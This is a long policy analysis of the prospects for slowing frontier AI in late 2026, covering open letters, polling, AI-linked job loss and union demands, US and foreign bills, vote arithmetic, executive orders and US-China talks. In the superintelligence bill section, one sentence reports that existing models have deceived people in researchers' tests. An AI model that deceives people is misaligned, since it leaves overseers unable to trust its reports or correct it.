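Open letters show what their signatories would endorse in public, so the exact request matters more than the number of signatures. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement contained no call for a slowdown, so someone who wanted faster progress along with more safety research could have signed it.

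The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. This range suggests that the idea can attract people from opposing political camps, but it doesn't show how many people in either camp agree with it.

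The letter *Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,100 signatories when it appeared in July 2026. Even if all of them were on the list of 19,874 addresses that AI Impacts used for its latest survey, they would make up only about 6% of it. The signature count would not show how many of the other 94% disagreed, how many agreed but feared for their jobs, and how many never saw the letter.

British lawmakers have mostly asked for oversight. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a statement from the campaign group ControlAI calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. These signatories were self-selected, and the House of Commons alone has 650 members. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its recommendation carries more institutional weight than the ControlAI statement because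 it comes from an official committee with members from both Houses. However, a regulator could oversee AI companies without delaying new models.

Of these groups, only the signatories of the superintelligence statement clearly favor a halt, and they are self-selected. Published researchers are split on how fast AI development should go, and the local officials and British parliamentarians support oversight. None of these surveys sampled members of the US Congress or their staff, whose votes and advice would decide whether a training halt happens.

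### Whether public opinion reaches legislators

Even legislators with no strong view on slowing AI might respond to a public majority for it, but they would have to know that the majority existed. Political scientists have found that politicians often misjudge their voters. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron asked US state politicians to estimate support for policies in their districts, then compared the estimates with actual opinion. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans by more.

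*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) found that senior congressional staffers also often misjudged what constituents wanted. Those who relied heavily on conservative and business groups for policy information gave more skewed estimates. Staffers also tended to assume that constituents shared their own opinions.

Neither study was about AI, and public opinion on AI may be easier to gauge in some ways. National polls on it have received wide coverage, and opponents of data centers express their views at local hearings and through ballot measures. But a voter who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast and never contacts her representative is much easier to overlook. A well-organized campaign for a pause could also make support look more intense than it is.

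Before a 2008 special session of the New Mexico legislature, Butler and Nickerson surveyed voters about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011). The effect might be smaller on a slowdown bill, because party leaders, the president and large companies would all be pressing for votes.

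Members of Congress would also need local figures to react to. CBS's national survey of 2,051 adults in September included only about five people per House district. To find out what her voters think of a pause, a representative would have to commission a separate poll or rely on a statistical estimate. Otherwise she would have only her own impression and the views of people who contact her office.

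## Job loss as a source of pressure to slow AI

If AI put many people out of work, general unease about AI could turn into organized pressure. Legislators can overlook voters who never contact them, but unions lobby, run campaigns and strike. That pressure could slow frontier AI only if people blamed AI for their job losses, organized, and demanded slower development instead of, say, retraining or severance pay.

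### Whether AI has cost people jobs

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month through June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take over. It found no economy-wide job loss. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group.

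Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. The shortfall relative to their less-exposed peers is therefore

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.19, or 19%

The 19% figure is a gap, though it is often read as a fall in the number of jobs. That fall was about 11%, and the rest of the gap comes from growth elsewhere. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more young people leaving or losing jobs, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Older workers show no comparable gap.

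Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

The main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring is remote work. Managers find it harder to train beginners at a distance, and many jobs that people can do from home are also ones AI can help with, so the two effects are easy to confuse. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the US, UK, Canada and Australia. When they estimated the effects separately, high exposure to AI and high suitability for remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they estimated both together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank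 sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, say their gap persists after they control for remote work. The studies measure different outcomes, and exposure to AI overlaps so much with exposure to remote work that the result can depend on how researchers measure each one. The timing also suggests that AI isn't the whole explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside.

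Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked a government household survey for signs that AI was shutting graduates out of work altogether, and found no spike in unemployment in summer 2026. The rate among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3% from June to August (Reporter.gr, *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*), within the 6.3% to 7.8% range of earlier summers since 2022 (TechRadar, *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*). It also didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two points to the rate, but this broader measure showed no significant increase for 2026 either.

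This doesn't refute the ADP finding. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a less exposed occupation widens the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure, but she doesn't count as unemployed. That would be a real loss for her, but such job changes would probably create less political pressure than mass unemployment.

Employers' announcements suggest a larger effect, at least in some months. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts announced job cuts and the reasons companies give for them. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, 160% more than a year earlier and 21% of the total. In November alone the number was 20,992, more than 16 times October's. But Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, notes that total announced cuts for the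 year were down 41%, to 692,510.

These figures are a poor measure of how many jobs AI has eliminated. A company may prefer to tell investors that it is automating than that its sales are weak, and some of the cuts are still years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The announcements may matter more for how they affect whom people blame for job losses.

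### Whether people blame AI

Most Americans already expect AI to reduce employment. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that in June 2026, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Similarly, a Quinnipiac poll in March found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities, up 14 points from a year before (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, 2026).

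Far fewer people worry about losing their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup poll, published in September, in which 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. That is well under half the share who expect losses somewhere in the economy. The questions differ in scope and time horizon, so the comparison is rough. Still, people who expect others to lose their jobs over 20 years have less reason to join a campaign than people who expect to lose their own.

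The autumn polls show the same mixture of optimism and worry. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, people expected AI to make the economy grow without adding jobs. In September, CBS News found that people who thought AI would take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it, and that concern about jobs was especially strong among those who wanted the government to restrict AI. Fear of job loss may therefore be adding to wider opposition to AI, but the poll can't show which came first, since people who already distrust AI may also expect the worst for employment. More workers in the CBS poll expected AI to make their own jobs easier than expected it to make them harder.

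People can also blame AI companies for job losses. In May polling, large majorities said that replacing human workers was a top reason these companies encourage people to use AI (CBS News, 2026).

More people can come to blame AI for job losses even if economists later conclude that it was a minor cause. In a survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). One graduate KERA interviewed had applied for about 450 jobs without an offer and thought AI might be part of the reason. That belief could affect her vote even if remote work is the real cause.

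### From grievance to organized politics

Automation has affected elections before. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen found that support for Trump in 2016 was higher in local labor markets where companies had adopted more industrial robots. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that western Europeans who were more vulnerable to robots were more likely to support the radical right.

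But neither result shows that voters wanted fewer robots. Trump campaigned on trade and immigration, and a laid-off factory worker could vote for him without thinking about automation. Job losses from AI could likewise help whichever candidate has the most appealing explanation for them.

Survey experiments on whether thinking about automation changes the policies people want have had mixed results. *No Rage Against the Machines* (Zhang, 2019) reports three experiments that told American workers about the effects of automation on jobs. The information convinced them that automation was a threat, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) surveyed workers in Spain and found that those who worried about new technology were no more likely to want compensation, but were more likely to support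 policies to slow technological change.

The Spanish result is better evidence that job fears could produce demand for a slowdown, because Gallego and colleagues asked about slowing. But their respondents were thinking about technology in workplaces, and someone who wants her employer to stop installing software may have no opinion about whether an AI laboratory trains a larger model. Both studies also date from before the present wave of AI, when the threat to office workers was more abstract.

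The way employers have adjusted so far also makes it hard for workers to organize. When companies hire fewer junior programmers, the people affected have never met and share no workplace, whereas a factory closure puts several hundred people in one town, often members of the same union, out of work on the same day. Unions mainly represent people who already have jobs, the group whose employment has held up best in the ADP data. Freelancers have some of the clearest losses. Writers on one online platform earned 5.2% less four months after ChatGPT's release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but US labor law doesn't give independent contractors the right to bargain collectively.

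### What workers have asked for

Workers who have organized around AI have mostly sought control over how their own employers use it. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The contract does not limit which models AI companies can train, although the writers' union reserved the right to argue that training on its members' scripts is unlawful.

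Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts took a harder line, striking for three days in October 2024, mainly over pay and automation. Their 2025 contract bars fully automated equipment but allows some semi-automated machinery if it comes with job guarantees. Trump publicly took their side in December 2024, saying the savings from automation were not worth the harm to workers. He now opposes slowing AI, which suggests that a politician can support workers against a particular kind of automation without wanting to slow AI in general.

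More recent agreements follow the writers' example. City workers in Oakland, California, voted 94.1% to authorize a strike in October 2026, then won a three-year contract that requires the city to retrain or reassign people whose jobs AI threatens, according to newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία* (2026). In early September, unions pressed Governor Gavin Newsom to sign nine bills on workplace AI, according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*. A ban on firing decisions made by AI alone became law that month, but employers in California can still have a manager fire someone and give the work to AI.

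National union leaders have generally made similar demands. In *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu, 2026), Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, says unions are not trying to block AI. In the federation's survey of 1,200 workers, 95% wanted people rather than AI to decide on hiring, firing and pay. But *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes rank-and-file resistance to union officials who embrace the technology.

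Other unions have a direct interest in faster growth because data center construction employs many electricians, plumbers and pipe fitters. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has asked its 900,000 members to urge elected officials to oppose any data center moratorium. A training halt that reduced demand for new data centers would threaten some of the same work, so the union might well lobby against that too.

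A clear exception came on December 1, 2026, when Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that could cause a catastrophe, until enforceable, independently verified safeguards were in place. In *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (Weingarten, 2026), she also called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. She criticized the industry for neglecting workers' economic security, but her condition for ending the pause is about safety, not employment. She made the call in her own newsletter, and it does not commit the union's members to campaign or strike for a pause.

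Her statement matters because it links the two concerns. A union that joins a coalition over safety can bring in members who worry mainly about their jobs. As of early December, though, it was one leader's position, and her union's federation was asking for something much milder.

### Whether workplace limits would slow training

Limits on AI at work could reduce developers' revenue and so slow frontier training, even if nobody asks for a slowdown. Businesses pay for AI partly because they expect to spend less on labor. If they have to keep or retrain the workers they would have replaced, some will buy less AI, and investors may be less willing to fund the next training run.

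The size of the effect depends on how much revenue developers lose and how much of their training budget comes from revenue. Suppose training budgets double every year, and a one-time loss cuts them by a fraction *c* but leaves the growth rate unchanged. A developer then reaches any given budget later by

delay = log₂[1 ÷ (1 − *c*)] years

If workplace rules cost a developer 5% of its revenue, and revenue pays for half of its training, its training budget falls by 2.5%, which causes a delay of about 13 days. A delay of about five months would require revenue to fall by half. These inputs are invented for illustration, but they suggest that only sweeping restrictions would cause a long delay.

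The rules that workers have won are narrow. A ban on firing decisions made solely by AI adds a human decision but removes almost no paid use of AI. It also doesn't address reduced hiring, which accounts for most of the gap among young workers in the ADP data. A retraining requirement raises the cost of replacing staff, but an employer can still buy AI to make those workers more productive.

Developers also have other sources of money. As of March, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Birnbaum. All four have large businesses that don't depend on selling AI. American workplace rules would not reduce sales abroad. If domestic sales fell, a developer could even switch some of its chips from serving customers to training.

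The effect could be larger if investors took early rules as a sign of stricter ones to come. Valuations depend on expected earnings, so a credible threat to ban the replacement of workers across whole industries could make capital scarcer before any such law took effect. The contracts and laws of 2023 to 2026 contain no such threat. They set terms for how employers use AI, on the assumption that employers will keep buying it.

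## Bills, votes and elections

By mid-September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Few would delay frontier AI. The most restrictive bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced in the Senate on September 23 (S. 5493) and Casar in the House the next day (H.R. 10538).

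### What the superintelligence bill would stop

The bill combines a temporary pause with permanent bans. The pause would halt training above the 10²⁵ threshold and, according to The Standard, stop companies from deploying unreleased systems. Companies could apparently keep selling models they had already released. But read literally, the bill's bar on modifying covered systems would stop them from retraining those models to fix a safety flaw.

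The threshold is low by 2026 standards. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, so the pause would cover many new models much weaker than today's best. Casar has stressed that the pause would not cover all AI. For example, a developer could still train a small, specialized model for medical research.

The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the safety rules the bill requires. The president would have to nominate a secretary, the Senate would have to confirm the nominee, and Congress would have to fund the department. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its component agencies just over three months after its founding law passed in November 2002, but those agencies already had staff and rules. A department built from scratch would probably need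 much longer.

Under this design, the pause would stay in force while the new department had no staff, so a president who disliked the pause could not end it by neglecting the department. His quickest way to end it would be to staff the department with people who would write weak rules.

After the pause, developers would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system, then get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). How much this would slow AI depends on how long the reviews would take and how many systems the department would reject.

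The permanent ban covers both superintelligence and systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Existing models have deceived people in researchers' tests, so a broad reading could outlaw products that millions of people use. The ban's reach would depend largely on how the department defined and tested for each characteristic.

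According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar also said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The ban could affect companies such as Anthropic that already use AI models to speed up their research, although people there still direct the work. If a little human direction were enough to exempt a project, the ban would change almost nothing at first.

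Under the bill, people who recklessly break certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Sanders's press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains is a legal action to dissolve the company and cancel its charter.

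Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times. Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for regulation, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

Opponents argue that the ban would sacrifice too many benefits. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called it a "profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. That objection is stronger against the permanent ban than against a short pause, since people could keep using existing models until development resumed.

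Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department toward such agreements, but the domestic pause would begin whether or not other countries joined. A legislator who wants to slow AI only if China does too would have reason to vote against the bill.

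### Narrower bills in Congress

Members of both parties have proposed bills that would not restrict most AI training. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several that followed the Hugging Face breach. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarizes an older one, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut).

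| Bill | What it would stop | Who decides | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Advanced training and new releases during a pause; superintelligence permanently | Congress starts the pause; a new department's readiness ends it | In committee since September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A company's AI development, if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The commerce secretary | In House Energy and Commerce since July 2026; Trahan was rewriting it in November |
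| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Nothing immediately; developers must be able to suspend or shut down advanced systems | Developers maintain the shutdown methods | Before the House since July 23, 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Release of a model above 10²⁶ operations until its developer discloses information for federal testing | The Department of Energy | In Senate Commerce since September 2025 |
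| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nothing; it asks for guidelines on tracking and controlling AI agents | The National Institute of Standards and Technology | Announced September 9, 2026; not yet introduced a week later |

The FRONTIER Act matters most for a slowdown because it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the danger were grave and immediate enough. A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organizations to assess how AI companies handle risks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan introduced the bill in July with four other sponsors.

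The act would not slow AI development by itself. The president can fire the commerce secretary, so a secretary under a president who opposed slowing AI would be unlikely to use the power the act grants. Even a willing secretary would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, which is hard when researchers disagree about what a model can do. But the power would remain available to later administrations, so after a serious incident a president could halt a company's training without waiting for Congress to pass a new law.

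The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would similarly make a later halt easier to carry out. The methods it requires could include cutting off users' access. Cutting off access works for a model running on the developer's own computers, but the developer cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is closer to a release restriction. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy detailed information about an advanced system, including its training data and parameters, before releasing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to superintelligence development, welcomes this in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* because the government would know what a system was before the public got access to it. But a company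 that had disclosed everything might still be able to release a model that tested poorly.

Noncompliance would cost at least $1 million a day. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could afford that minimum, which comes to $365 million for a full year. The threat of being unable to release a model legally would probably deter it more.

The bill would also give the energy secretary 360 days from enactment to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the testing program would develop options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Congress would have to pass another law to adopt most of these options.

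### How the FRONTIER Act reached its committee

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page bipartisan discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. The draft covered research funding, school curriculums and workforce programs as well as AI safety. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They split it up so that each committee would get only the parts within its jurisdiction.

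The House Science Committee approved 11 less contentious bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He wanted to combine the bills into one for a floor vote in December.

Early in September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to fast-track AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov. But House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 13 that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House had only one more week in session before its election break. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the floor.

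The June draft would also preempt state laws on how developers build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. Many Democrats dislike this concession to AI companies, which would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The narrower preemption in Trahan's November rewrite might win over more Democrats, but it would also remove one of the main reasons for companies and Republicans to accept a new federal power.

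### What the states have done

The state bill that came closest to restricting releases was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

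California then took a milder approach. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require them to get permission before training or releasing a model. The workplace law that California adopted in September 2026 doesn't restrict model training either.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is much closer to SB 53. Illinois also has a frontier law, SB 315. Trahan's office describes the California, New York and Illinois measures as safety laws that the federal draft would replace.

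None of this amounts to a pause. In both California and New York, the legislature was willing to restrict releases but the governor was not. Democrats' gains in governorships will therefore lead to stricter laws only if the new governors are more willing to oppose AI companies than Newsom and Hochul were.

States can still try to regulate AI because Congress has declined to stop them. In 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year block on most state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill. Some Republicans objected, including Senator Josh Hawley, and CBN News noted that the block also faced a Senate rule requiring provisions in such a bill to relate directly to the budget. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the block.

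The Senate was less united than that count suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the block, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, and he had already said he would try again with a separate bill. The senators were also voting on whether states could regulate AI at all, a much easier question than whether to halt training.

### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three undecided in the latest count. They won the Senate 56 to 44, counting Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them.

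The table assumes that every member votes. It shows how many Republican votes Democrats would need if all Democrats voted yes, and if about one in ten voted no (26 in the House and six in the Senate).

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if Democrats are united | Republicans needed if one in ten Democrats votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 | 10 |
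| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 17 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 | 57 |

House Democrats could now lose the votes of 41 of their own members and still have the 218 needed to pass a bill. Ending debate in the Senate would take the votes of about one in 11 Republicans. Overriding a veto would take a quarter of Senate Republicans and about 18% of House Republicans, which is 31 members, or 28 if Democrats won all three undecided seats.

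Republican absences could help override a veto but not end debate. Ending debate requires 60 votes however many senators turn up, while an override requires two-thirds of those voting. With all 56 Democrats in favor, an override would pass the Senate without any Republican votes if at least 16 Republicans stayed away, leaving no more than 28 senators to vote against it. In the House, at least 44 Republicans would have to stay away. Absences on that scale are very unlikely, although some members might find it easier to miss the vote than to oppose a president of their own party.

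Four Republican senators might well support some AI oversight. Hawley already sponsors a bill that would delay releases, and WLRN reports that John Thune, the Republican leader, joined Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, in reviving an AI safety bill. But a senator who supports testing may still oppose a halt, and there is little sign that 11 Republicans would defy Trump to support one.

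Democrats have not agreed on a halt either. Sanders and Casar said in September that their bill should be a top priority if the party won both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor, wants a pause at the top of the agenda on "day 1". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who often sides with progressives, called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Liccardo wants Congress to finish Obernolte's bill. Someone worried about catastrophic risk could hold any of these positions, but only the sponsors' bill would stop training across the industry.

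### The lame-duck session and the new committees

Congress is now in a lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress. Republicans control both chambers until early January, so those who want to preempt state laws have a reason to bargain before they lose their majorities. Democrats can expect better terms if they wait, although waiting means reintroducing every bill.

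The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to pass before January. Trahan was still changing the text in November, which left little time for a hearing, a committee vote and passage in both chambers. The superintelligence bill is even less likely to pass. Its Senate version is in the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs until the new Congress begins.

Democrats will take over every committee in January, and the most important change for a slowdown bill may be that its supporters can get hearings. A chair can call company executives to testify and put a bill to a vote without any Republican support. But no single committee is responsible for frontier AI, and three House committees already share the main bills.

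A special panel could bring this work together, which is why some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against one. If they succeed, several chairs may write competing bills, and party leaders will have to choose among them. Any chair could also delay a broad bill that needed their committee's approval. Rivalry might speed up narrow measures, since each chair would want to pass the first AI law. But a bill that both halts training and creates a federal department is harder to fit within one committee's jurisdiction.

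House leaders could still bring a slowdown bill to the floor in 2027 knowing that it would fail in the Senate or that Trump would veto it. The vote would show how many members will go on record in support of a halt. It could also matter for the 2028 presidential race. The Los Angeles Times reports that possible candidates, including Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, were already rushing out AI proposals in September. A new president in January 2029 might sign a bill that Trump would have vetoed.

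### Legislatures abroad

A bill in the British Parliament has a similar aim to the Sanders-Casar bill but is even less likely to pass. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the draft would prohibit developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom, restrict its precursors and start a British effort to negotiate an international agreement. A British ban could directly affect Google DeepMind, a leading developer with its headquarters in London. But the bill is a private member's bill without government sponsorship, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

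The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same number used in the House version of the Sanders-Casar bill. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but they can keep training.

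## Presidential policy and talks between the United States and China

Trump can veto any slowdown bill until January 2029, and only his administration can negotiate a slowdown with China. As of early December 2026, he still opposed slowing frontier AI, although he had begun to speak of "joint guardrails" with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

### The administration's written policy

The main statement of policy is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026). In its opening section, Trump attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order also creates a category of "covered frontier models" that developers can voluntarily let the government examine early. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*,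 the order treats these models as potentially dual-use, meaning that they could have military or criminal uses as well as civilian ones.

Some people involved in drafting the order wanted to make testing mandatory, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, got them to accept a voluntary process with a 30-day limit on testing before release. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for a clause stating that nothing in its section of the order authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

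Officials can't use that section as legal authority for a licensing system, but it doesn't promise that they will never block a model. They keep whatever powers they have under other laws, and that same month the administration used an export-control order to intervene against a model.

On September 24, the day he hosted Xi at the White House, Trump said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). His reason was that new guardrails could cause the United States to lose its lead.

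### What the White House accord requires

Five days later, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text, in which each company commits to four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for hacking and for help with biological or chemical threats
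- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The accord sets no limit on training and does not require a company to stop if an audit goes badly. A board committee might decide that only a pause would fix a problem, but that would be the company's own choice. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass quite different tests. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

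On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on December 3 and set the first deadlines. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. It will be easy to see whether they hire auditors on time, but much harder to tell whether the auditors can change a company's plans.

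### The dialogue with China

According to Stan (*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026), Trump and Xi first discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. Their governments then held a first AI dialogue shortly before the September summit, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

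The summit made the talks official. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements. On September 25, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November". China's State Council announced both a day later, but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in November".

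The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The Chinese announcement used "AI" throughout. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not just for the systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not a negotiation about whether to build superintelligence. On September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term where the law allows and to propose a definition within 60 days.

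On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always align. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

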